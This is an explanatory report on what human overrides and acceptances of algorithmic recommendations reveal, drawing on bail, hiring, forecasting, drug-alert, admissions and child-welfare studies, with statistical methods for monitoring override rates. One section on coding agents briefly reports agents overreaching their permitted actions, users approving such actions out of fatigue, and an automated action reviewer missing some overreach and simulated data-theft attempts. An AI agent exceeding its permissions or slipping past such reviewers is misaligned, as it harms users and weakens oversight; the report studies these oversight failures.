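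Those checks cover what a judge wants for the public, but she may also consider how a decision could affect her personally. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and Albright reads the results as consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge might, for example, feel safer releasing someone if she can point to a recommendation afterwards. Her overrides would then depend partly on how much blame she is willing to risk.

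Judges also set conditions for release. At the same risk score, skilled judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely than unskilled ones to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. If supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will look better at predicting who is safe to release than she is. The comparison with the algorithm can't fully separate skill at prediction from skill at setting conditions.

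The extrapolation is also open to question. Judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, so estimating the misconduct rate for all defendants requires extending the line beyond the data. With a more flexible line, the estimated rate is 13.5% instead of 14.7%, which would make the judges look worse. In a more cautious analysis, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

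The result looks solid for this court, but it may not apply to operators who can find out more. These judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail. The judges therefore had far less chance to gather useful private information than a clerk who can make phone calls.

### Hiring managers and demand planners

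Managers who overrule a hiring test provide similar evidence. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job. An online test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. The data from after the test was introduced cover 91,000 hires by 445 managers.

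The main measure of a hire's quality was how long the person stayed. This matters to the firms because half of the workers leave within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, even when the comparison adjusted for applicants' test scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something good about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better hires. The firms also recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

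Comparing managers avoids guessing how rejected applicants would have performed, but it has two weaknesses. The data do not include job offers, so if every green applicant turned a manager down, her yellow hire looks like an exception. A manager may also have had unusually weak green applicants that month. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit both problems.

In these firms, managers who overrode more had worse results, while among the bail judges the override rate wasn't significantly linked to performance. An organisation can't assume either pattern without checking outcomes.

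Forecasting allows a more direct test, because a company learns how much it sold regardless of the forecast. It can score each override by comparing the system's forecast and the planner's version with actual sales, although sales understate demand when a product runs out. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, did this with more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average.

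Larger adjustments tended to improve the forecast more, while small ones often made it worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. If the system forecasts 1,000 units, a planner who cuts the figure to 600 probably has a specific reason, such as a big customer cancelling, while one who raises it to 1,020 may just be tinkering.

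An earlier working paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the share of forecasts that planners changed.

| Company | Forecasts | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 8% |

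Only 19% of the 66,068 forecasts were adjusted, so the evidence on overrides comes from roughly 12,500 cases. The paper cites experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. That may explain some of the small, harmful changes, especially at one company where planners adjusted 92% of the forecasts.

### Expert reviews of overridden drug alerts

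Hospitals have mostly judged overrides by having a second person review them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of drug alerts, most of which had pharmacists or doctors assess the overrides. The overall share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and the results varied widely even within one type of alert.

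| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |

The range for kidney function should be wider still, because the review's table includes a study with a rate of 12%. When rates vary this much, a hospital can't assume that another hospital's rate applies to its own alerts.

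Judging an override "appropriate" also doesn't mean that the alert was wrong. Reviewers usually accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", which don't dispute the alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers approved 338 of 496 overrides and judged 158 inappropriate (32%, although the text describes it as over a third). The sample consisted of eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the rate may differ for other doctors. In 121 of the approved overrides, doctors had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed that they did so in only 43. In the other 78, the alert may have been right and the patient went without the monitoring that was supposed to make the override safe.

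A review or audit of overrides alone doesn't show how reviewers would have judged the accepted alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) covered both kinds of alert at an emergency department in Seoul. Three clinicians examined 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as followed. They judged 7% of the overridden alerts and 7.7% of the followed ones clinically relevant. On those figures, whether a doctor overrode an alert had almost no connection with whether the reviewers considered it relevant.

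However, the log counted an alert as followed if the doctor deleted the prescription, even if she entered the same one again soon afterwards. Park and colleagues reclassified these cases as overrides when the doctor re-entered the prescription within 48 hours. This changed at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed. The corrected figures, which exclude six cases that the reviewers couldn't decide, are quite different.

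| Alert | Doctor overrode it | Doctor followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 15 | 13 |
| Not relevant | 340 | 8 |

Doctors overrode 54% of the relevant alerts and 98% of the irrelevant ones, so they could tell them apart to some degree. But they were only about 1.8 times as likely to override an irrelevant alert as a relevant one. About 96% of the overridden alerts were irrelevant, compared with 93% of all the alerts in the table, so an override only slightly raises the probability that an alert was irrelevant.

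These numbers should be read with caution. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts because doctors overrode them often, and they sampled followed alerts far more heavily than they occurred in practice. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant (a kappa of 0.47), and less about whether the doctor had responded appropriately (0.28). A hospital that relies on second review should have at least two people judge each case independently and publish how often they agree.

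### Child-welfare staff who noticed faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers evidence that operators' objections are more than noise, although the bail and hiring studies might suggest otherwise. The study covers a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the score's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers could later work out the correct scores.

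Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, and they were making real decisions about families. This is better evidence about working professionals than the picture tasks in *Misplaced Trust*, and it supports the same conclusion.

"Wrong" has a narrower meaning here than in the bail study. A score was faulty if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, whether or not the child was in danger. Staff who have read a family's history may well notice that a score doesn't fit it, but predicting better than a model with correct data is much harder. The two findings are therefore compatible. An override may be good evidence of incorrect inputs but poor evidence that the model weighs its inputs badly, which is one reason to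 give "the system's data is wrong" its own reason code.

### A test for whether operators add information

Operators can be less accurate than a model and still know things that would improve it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. Write $X$ for the model's inputs, $D$ for the operator's decision and $Y$ for the true outcome. The hypothesis to test is

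$$Y \perp D \mid X,$$

which means that once the inputs are known, the operator's decision gives no further information about the outcome. If the data contradict this, the operator is drawing on something that no model could learn from those inputs alone, however well its developers trained it.

The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same inputs. In accounts, a pair could be two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount, with the same score. If the clerk's decisions contain no information beyond the inputs, swapping her decisions within a pair should not change, on average, how well they match the truth. The test swaps decisions at random within each pair, measures the match, and repeats this many times. If her real decisions match the truth better than nearly all of the shuffled versions, she probably knew something that the inputs don't contain.

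A pair matters only if the clerk held one invoice and paid the other, and exactly one of the two was faulty. In any other pair, such as one where she paid both invoices or both were faulty, a swap changes nothing. Suppose there are 20 pairs that matter. By chance alone, she would have held the faulty invoice in about ten. If she held it in 16, the result is hard to attribute to chance, since a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 0.6% of the time.

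Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. These decisions appeared to contain information that a standard screening score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost that information.

A positive result doesn't show which overrides were right or what the operator knew. It can also come from pairs that are not quite alike, such as when the clerk held the larger of two invoices and larger invoices contain more errors. In medicine and student advising, the decision can also change the outcome. The accounts department doesn't have this problem, because holding an invoice doesn't make it faulty. But every useful pair includes an invoice that the clerk paid, so the firm must have audited some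 of its paid invoices to know whether they were faulty.

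## What accepted recommendations and low override rates show

In the audited month, clerks accepted 880 recommendations, and the audit suggested that about 88 of those were wrong. A clerk who overrides a recommendation has usually at least noticed it, but an acceptance may not involve any judgement at all. She might accept for any of these reasons:

- She checked the invoice and agrees.
- She clicked without looking.
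- She looked but couldn't tell, because the screen doesn't show what she would need to know.
- She had doubts, and the recommendation changed her mind.
- She still has doubts, but she would be in trouble if she departed from the recommendation and turned out to be wrong.

Operators may accept a recommendation because they reached the same conclusion independently, because they clicked without looking, or because they gave up a justified doubt too easily. Only the first gives independent evidence that the recommendation was right, so a developer who treats every acceptance as a correct answer is partly counting the system's own influence. The other two are forms of automation bias. In *Misplaced Trust*, for example, participants followed 71% of the incorrect recommendations.

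### When departing from the recommendation is costly

McLaughlin and Spiess show how fear of blame affects whether people accept recommendations. In their example, the person and the machine each have a random number, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. When mistakes are equally serious and there is no penalty for wrongly overriding the machine, the person overrides 25% of recommendations and errs in 12.5% of cases.

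Now add a penalty of $d$ times the cost of an ordinary mistake. When the machine recommends caution, its number is above 0.5, so a person whose own number is $h$ (below 0.5) puts the chance of a bad outcome at $2h$. She departs from the advice only if $2h$ is below her new cut-off, $1/(2+d)$. The opposite recommendation is the mirror image, so her override rate is

$$k = \frac{1}{2(2+d)}.$$

A share $k$ of her overrides prove wrong, and she makes mistakes in $\tfrac14 - k + 2k^2$ of all cases.

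| Penalty | Override rate | Overrides that prove right | Mistakes in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Equal to the cost of a mistake | 16.7% | 83.3% | 13.9% |
| Twice the cost | 12.5% | 87.5% | 15.6% |
| Eight times the cost | 5% | 95% | 20.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | – | 25% |

Acceptance rises from 75% to 100% and mistakes double, even though the machine and the clerk have as much information as before. The remaining overrides become more accurate because the clerk overrides only when she is nearly certain. A manager who tracked override accuracy would therefore think the clerks were improving.

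McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never reduces adherence and never improves outcomes. In some settings, the person does worse with a recommendation than without one.

Operators often face a larger penalty for too little caution than for too much. A doctor may be sued for skipping a recommended test and missing a disease, but may annoy an insurer by ordering an unnecessary one. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. Acceptances of cautious recommendations are therefore probably weaker evidence than acceptances of risky ones.

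One remedy McLaughlin and Spiess propose is to give no recommendation when the model is unsure. If operators face no penalty in those cases, the operator and the system can always do at least as well together as the better of them would alone. The firm could also learn from those cases how operators decide unaided. Their analysis is theoretical, though, and doesn't measure the size of the penalty in any real workplace.

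### Agreement without influence in college admissions

An operator can also agree with a system because both are responding to the same facts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective US university that separated this kind of agreement from the system's influence. The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one set of past applications. Each turned its prediction into a score from 1 to 10.

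For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see, and the officers didn't know which model had produced it. For the 14,305 applicants (73.2%) whose two scores differed, chance decided whether officers saw the higher or the lower one. This design avoided giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. The estimated effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened.

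Yet admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. The models had learned from past admissions decisions, using much of the same material that officers read, so their scores would have largely matched officers' decisions even if no officer had looked at them. The agreement in the log therefore doesn't show that officers relied on the scores.

The result is not conclusive. Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point, but with an admission rate of about 4%, a one-point increase would mean a quarter more admissions. They also can't tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences. The score was only a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, so a clerk who sees the word "Hold" may respond differently than the officers did.

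Other evidence suggests the opposite. Lee and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, contrary to what *Misplaced Trust* found. How far recommendations sway people has to be measured in each workplace.

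The invoice firm could copy the admissions design. Suppose two equally accurate versions of its model disagree about 200 invoices, and the software randomly picks which version's recommendation to show. If clerks hold 60 of the 100 invoices marked "hold" and 20 of the 100 marked "pay", the recommendation changed about 40% of the decisions. If they instead hold 41 of the first group and 39 of the second, they are mostly deciding for themselves, and their acceptances are much closer to independent evidence.

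### Fatigue and the easier click

People who see too many recommendations may stop considering them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for this at a network of health centres in and around New York. The number of alerts and the effort of finding the useful ones might overload clinicians, or clinicians might grow used to an alert over time. Over three and a half years, the 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in the study received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

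The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for a further fall.

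These comparisons are between clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, even though the analysis adjusted for how many conditions their patients had. A doctor who dismisses the fifth copy of a reminder may also be repeating a considered decision from the first four. An organisation that counts each repeat as a new override will overstate disagreement.

Fatigue makes doctors override more reminders, because dismissing a reminder lets them get back to their patients. It has the opposite effect when a program asks for permission, because approving is the quickest way to get on with the work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for AI agents, describes how worn-out users become more likely to ignore warnings or to grant too many permissions.

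Suppose an invoice system recommends paying 900 invoices and holding 100 in each of two months. Paying an invoice takes one click, while holding one requires a form and a phone call.

| | "Pay" overridden | "Hold" overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 54 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 7.4% |
| Busy month | 9 of 900 | 65 of 100 | 7.4% |

In the busy month, clerks have almost stopped checking for errors in invoices that the system recommends paying, and they pay most of those it recommends holding. The overall override rate hasn't changed, so the firm should report the rate for each kind of recommendation separately.

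### How people approve and interrupt coding agents

Coding agents are programs that edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf, often asking permission first. Each request is a recommendation that the user can accept or reject. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that this happened, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

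Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in about 9% of its turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

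Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a log of rejected requests would miss much of the experienced users' oversight. Actions that run automatically also don't belong in the override rate.

People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, and some of the rise may come from users changing a default setting they never liked. Not every interruption is a disagreement, either. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

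Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reported these figures about its own product, but they include a measure of success, which the 93% figure lacks.

Approval can fail as a check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the user's files, so even a careful user might not have known what she was approving. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

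*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of each action with automated review and with rules that users wrote in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that 113 people took part in that study, and that a human explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. For their own study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since these may reflect fatigue. They also want tools to record whether a user is rejecting one action or the whole approach.

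### Tests that separate agreement from inattention

When decisions concern people, an organisation may have a legal reason to check whether its reviewers are paying attention. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as fully automated. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who rejects a job applicant with a click because of a low automated score. But a careful reviewer would also routinely agree with an excellent system, so the organisation needs evidence beyond the override rate.

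#### Judgements recorded first

The firm can ask clerks to decide a random sample of invoices before they see the recommendation, and then let them change their minds. Suppose one clerk decides 200 invoices this way. Her first decision differs from the recommendation in 24 cases, and she switches to the recommendation in 20 of them. Her final override rate is 2%, but her independent decisions differed from the recommendation in 12% of cases. If an audit finds that the recommendation was right in 15 of the 20 switches, seeing it helped her, but if it was right in only five, the firm would have done better with her first decisions.

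The first judgement matters because the people whose final choices are closest to a recommendation may have been close to it before they saw it. This was true of most such participants in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment with 400 people that measured how far their choices were from an AI's recommendation before and after they saw it. On average, a participant who started one unit further from the recommendation than another ended 0.925 units further from it.

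If the firm also asks the clerk how likely the invoice is to be faulty, before and after she sees the recommendation, it can separate persuasion from fear of blame. If the recommendation persuades her, her estimate will change. If she is afraid of blame, she may still think the invoice is 70% likely to be faulty but pay it anyway. This only works if she trusts that an honest answer won't count against her. Asking for an estimate first also makes her look at the invoice, so the test shows what she concludes when she checks, but not whether she normally checks.

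#### Decision time and model confidence

If reading an invoice and its order takes at least 20 seconds, a clerk who accepts after two seconds hasn't read them. A long time is weaker evidence that she has, so the log should also record whether she opened the order. Faster reviews may also mean that the recommendations were good and needed less work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which code changes written partly by AI went through faster and with fewer review comments than changes written by people alone. The code may have been cleaner, or the reviewers may have been less careful.

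The firm can also compare override rates at different scores. If the model is calibrated, recommendations to pay invoices scored 0.45 are wrong 45% of the time, and those scored 0.05 are wrong 5% of the time. Clerks who check the invoices should therefore override far more of the recommendations scored 0.45. An override rate of 2% at both scores suggests that they aren't checking or can't recognise the errors. The firm should hide the scores during this test, since a clerk who sees them could override every high-scoring recommendation without reading the invoice.

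#### Seeded cases

The most direct test is to plant deliberate errors and count how many the clerks catch. ICO's *Human review* suggests something similar called mystery shopping, where an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

Suppose two firms each issue 1,000 real recommendations in a month. Clerks at each firm override 20 of them, and a check finds that 18 of those overrides were right. Each firm also plants 50 recommendations to pay invoices it knows are faulty.

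| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on real recommendations | 2% | 2% |
| Seeded errors caught | 3 of 50 (6%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Estimated wrong recommendations among the real ones | 18 / 0.06 = 300 | 18 / 0.90 = 20 |
| Of these, accepted | 282 | 2 |

Firm B's low override rate is good evidence that its model is accurate, because its clerks catch nearly all the errors and still find few. If Firm A's clerks had overridden 2% of recommendations at random, they would have caught one seeded error on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. Their override rate is almost no evidence of whether the model is accurate.

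The estimate of 300 is very rough because clerks at firm A caught only three seeds. The number of wrong recommendations there could be about 110 or more, whereas the same calculation for firm B gives a range of 19 to 23. Both estimates also assume that clerks spot real errors as often as seeded ones. Firm A can test this assumption by auditing 60 randomly chosen acceptances. If the estimate is right, about 17 of them will be wrong.

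Seeded errors may well be easier to spot than real ones. Anthropic tested a program that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that staff had refused or that were later flagged as going too far, but only 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contained different kinds of action and the reviewer was software. Still, a firm would do better to reuse errors from its own audits than to invent obvious ones, although it can then test only for kinds of error that somebody has already found.

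The software has to stop any seeded invoice that a clerk misses. Without that safeguard, firm A would have paid 47 faulty invoices. The software should also tell the clerk that an invoice was seeded as soon as she responds, before she phones a supplier about a problem that doesn't exist. A hospital can't safely plant a wrong dose in a real patient's treatment, so it would have to use simulated patients, and doctors may behave differently if they know the patients aren't real.

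Seeding errors can also damage trust in a good system. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which a single visible error significantly reduced people's reliance on an algorithm's advice, while a similar human error had little effect. A clerk who catches a planted error and mistakes it for a real one may start rejecting sound recommendations.

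The firm should tell clerks that it uses seeds, though not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, and the result would then no longer describe how they worked before. Fifty seeds would also raise the share of wrong recommendations at firm B from 2% to nearly 7%, and clerks who encounter errors more often may look harder for them. Spreading the seeds over several months reduces this problem but delays the result.

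The firms should also exclude the seeds from their ordinary statistics. If firm B counted them, its override rate would be 6.2%, compared with 2.2% at firm A, and firm B would appear to have the bigger problem even though it has the better model and more careful clerks. Neither firm should use the results to rank individuals, because 50 seeds shared among five clerks is only ten each, and the difference between catching seven and nine could easily be luck.

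## Override-rate thresholds for reviewing a model

Audits and seeded cases take too much work to run on every part of a system every week. The override rate takes almost no work to calculate, so an organisation can monitor it and look more closely when it changes. The review threshold is how much the rate must change before somebody investigates. US bank supervisors have given advice on overrides since at least 2007, but they have not always agreed about what a high rate means.

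### What bank supervisors have asked for

A bank that uses credit scores usually lends to applicants above a cut-off and refuses the rest. A loan officer who lends to someone below the cut-off makes a low-side override, and one who refuses someone above it makes a high-side override.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, at first saw overrides mainly as a threat to the score. Its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) tells examiners that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off and leaves the bank unable to measure how well its scoring works. The manual allows for a temporary rise when a bank adopts a new system that its staff don't trust yet.

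In 2011 other US supervisors issued guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, that attributes overrides more to problems with the model. The FDIC later adopted it, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes a high override rate as "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". The same applies if overrides consistently improve the model's performance.

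How often people override a model and whether their overrides improve results can lead to different conclusions about the model. The bail judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm. At most of the supply-chain companies, planners' adjustments improved the forecasts, which would be a reason to review the forecasting model even if the planners had adjusted very few forecasts.

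The guidance gives no figure for a "high" rate, but it warns that people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer paid by the number of loans she makes will probably notice mistaken refusals and overlook mistaken approvals, so a bank should set separate thresholds for low-side and high-side overrides.

On 17 April 2026 the US supervisors replaced this text with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), which doesn't mention overrides. Banks are to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and if these keep differing by more than a threshold the bank has set, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". The guidance is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. It covers other AI models but excludes generative and agentic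 AI as too new, so a bank whose language model drafts loan recommendations has to work out its own rules.

European rules require banks to take overrides into account when they calibrate default probabilities to long-run default rates, according to an answer on the European Banking Authority's website. The question was about borrowers whose default rate falls between the model's prediction and the lower rate implied by their ratings after staff overrides. For example, the model might predict 4% and the staff 2%, while 3% default. The staff were right to lower the estimate but lowered it too far, which an override rate could not have revealed.

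### Why a single fixed number doesn't work

Some people use fixed thresholds. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, quotes the alert researcher David Bates as saying that an alert should change what the clinician does at least a third of the time, and ideally half, which implies a maximum override rate of about 67%. In lending, a reader of BankersOnline had heard of a much lower threshold, with examiners investigating any lender that overrides more than 10% of its credit scores. The site replied that this was roughly the "word on the street" but not a written rule, and the examiners were concerned about possible discrimination rather than a faulty score.

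The right number depends on what an interruption costs and what a changed decision is worth. Suppose each alert costs the clinician $c$, each changed decision is worth $v$, and a share $a$ of alerts leads to a change. The alert is worth showing if

$$a\,v > c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad a > \frac{c}{v}.$$

Requiring at least one in three alerts to change a decision is therefore right only if a changed decision is worth three interruptions. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a hospital system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours, or just under five seconds each. Preventing a dangerous allergic reaction is worth far more than the fifteen seconds that three alerts take, so an alert that does this could be worth keeping even if doctors override it 95% of the time or more. Each extra alert also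 adds to fatigue, however, so the burden is greater than the five seconds alone.

This calculation helps decide whether a recommendation should appear at all. To notice a problem with a model, an organisation needs to compare the override rate with its usual level.

### Limits based on the usual rate

Suppose the invoice firm has grown, and its clerks now see 400 recommendations a week. They still override 12% of them on average, but the weekly figure will vary by chance. If $p$ is the usual rate and $n$ the number of recommendations, the standard error of the weekly rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here about 1.6 percentage points. Manufacturers have long used *control limits* three standard errors either side of the usual rate:

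$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.12 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400}}.$$

The limits are 7.1% and 16.9%, so the firm would investigate after any week with 28 or fewer overrides, or 68 or more. If nothing has changed, the upper limit should produce a false alarm about once in ten years.

The limits are much wider when there are fewer recommendations. The right-hand column gives the chance that the firm would notice within one week if the true rate rose from 12% to 18%.

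| Recommendations a week | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of noticing a rise to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 25.8% | 10% |
| 400 | 7.1% | 16.9% | 72% |
| 1,600 | 9.6% | 14.4% | Over 99% |

With 50 recommendations there is no lower limit, because three standard errors below 12% is less than zero. A week without overrides is unusual only if it has at least 67 recommendations.

A firm can also choose its minimum sample by deciding how large a change it wants to catch. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the override rate from 12% to 18%, it needs about 470 recommendations. For a rise to 24%, about 125 are enough. A team that sees 50 recommendations a week would need two or three months of data to catch the smaller change.

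#### What the lower limit is for

An unusually low rate deserves the same attention as a high one. It can result from a better model, inattentive clerks, fear of blame or a faulty log. In the original month, 50 of the 120 overrides were modifications, so if a software update stopped the log from recording modifications, the rate would drop from 12% to 7%, the lower limit. The firm should check the log first, then run seeded cases or audit accepted recommendations to see whether clerks still catch errors.

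#### Where the limits can go wrong

The formula assumes that overrides are independent. If one supplier sends twenty invoices with the same odd charge, a clerk may override all twenty for the same reason, and one problem will be counted as twenty. Weekly rates will then vary more than the formula predicts. The firm can allow for this by setting the limits from the variation it has observed. If the weekly rate over the past six months had a standard deviation of 2.5 points instead of 1.6, the limits would be 4.5% and 19.5%.

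The usual rate is also an estimate. If the firm calculated its 12% from one month of 1,000 recommendations, the true rate could easily be from 10% to 14%. At 14%, the upper limit of 16.9% would give a false alarm about every 20 weeks instead of every ten years.

With a very large number of recommendations, the formula sets limits that are too narrow. A hospital that issues 34,500 alerts a week would have limits less than one percentage point either side of its usual rate, and harmless changes would constantly cross them. Such a hospital should also decide how large a change has to be before it matters.

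Control limits detect only changes in the override rate. The clerks never overrode a recommendation on the printing invoices, so the usual rate would have been zero and would never have crossed a limit. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, even if nothing looked wrong, and a firm that relies on thresholds also needs scheduled reviews.

### Slow drift

Three-standard-error limits detect sudden jumps well but small, lasting rises poorly. If the true override rate goes from 12% to 14% and stays there, the firm will wait 20 weeks on average for an alarm.

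A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, notices this sooner because it adds up small excesses from week to week. The firm first picks a reference value between the usual rate and the smallest rise it wants to catch, here 13%. If $r_t$ is the override rate in week $t$, in per cent, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - 13).$$

Each week with an override rate above 13% adds to a running total, and each week below 13% subtracts from it. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of low rates can't offset a later rise. The firm investigates when the total reaches 6.

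| Week | Override rate | Minus 13 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 13.0% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 15.0% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 12.5% | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 16.0% | 3.0 | 7.0 |

None of these weeks is above 16.9%, but the total crosses 6 in week 7. With these settings, a lasting rise to 14% takes an average of about seven weeks to detect, compared with 20 weeks for the ordinary limit. Both rules give a false alarm roughly once in eight to ten years. A second total, which adds up how far each week falls below 11%, would catch a slow decline.

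A hospital in Seoul had this kind of drift. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million drug alerts there from July 2016 to December 2017, after the hospital introduced a new records system. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription, which doctors could ignore. The overall override rate was 61.9%. The rate began to rise around month 12, and on average a doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Rates rose across the whole hospital and tended to rise more among doctors who received more alerts.

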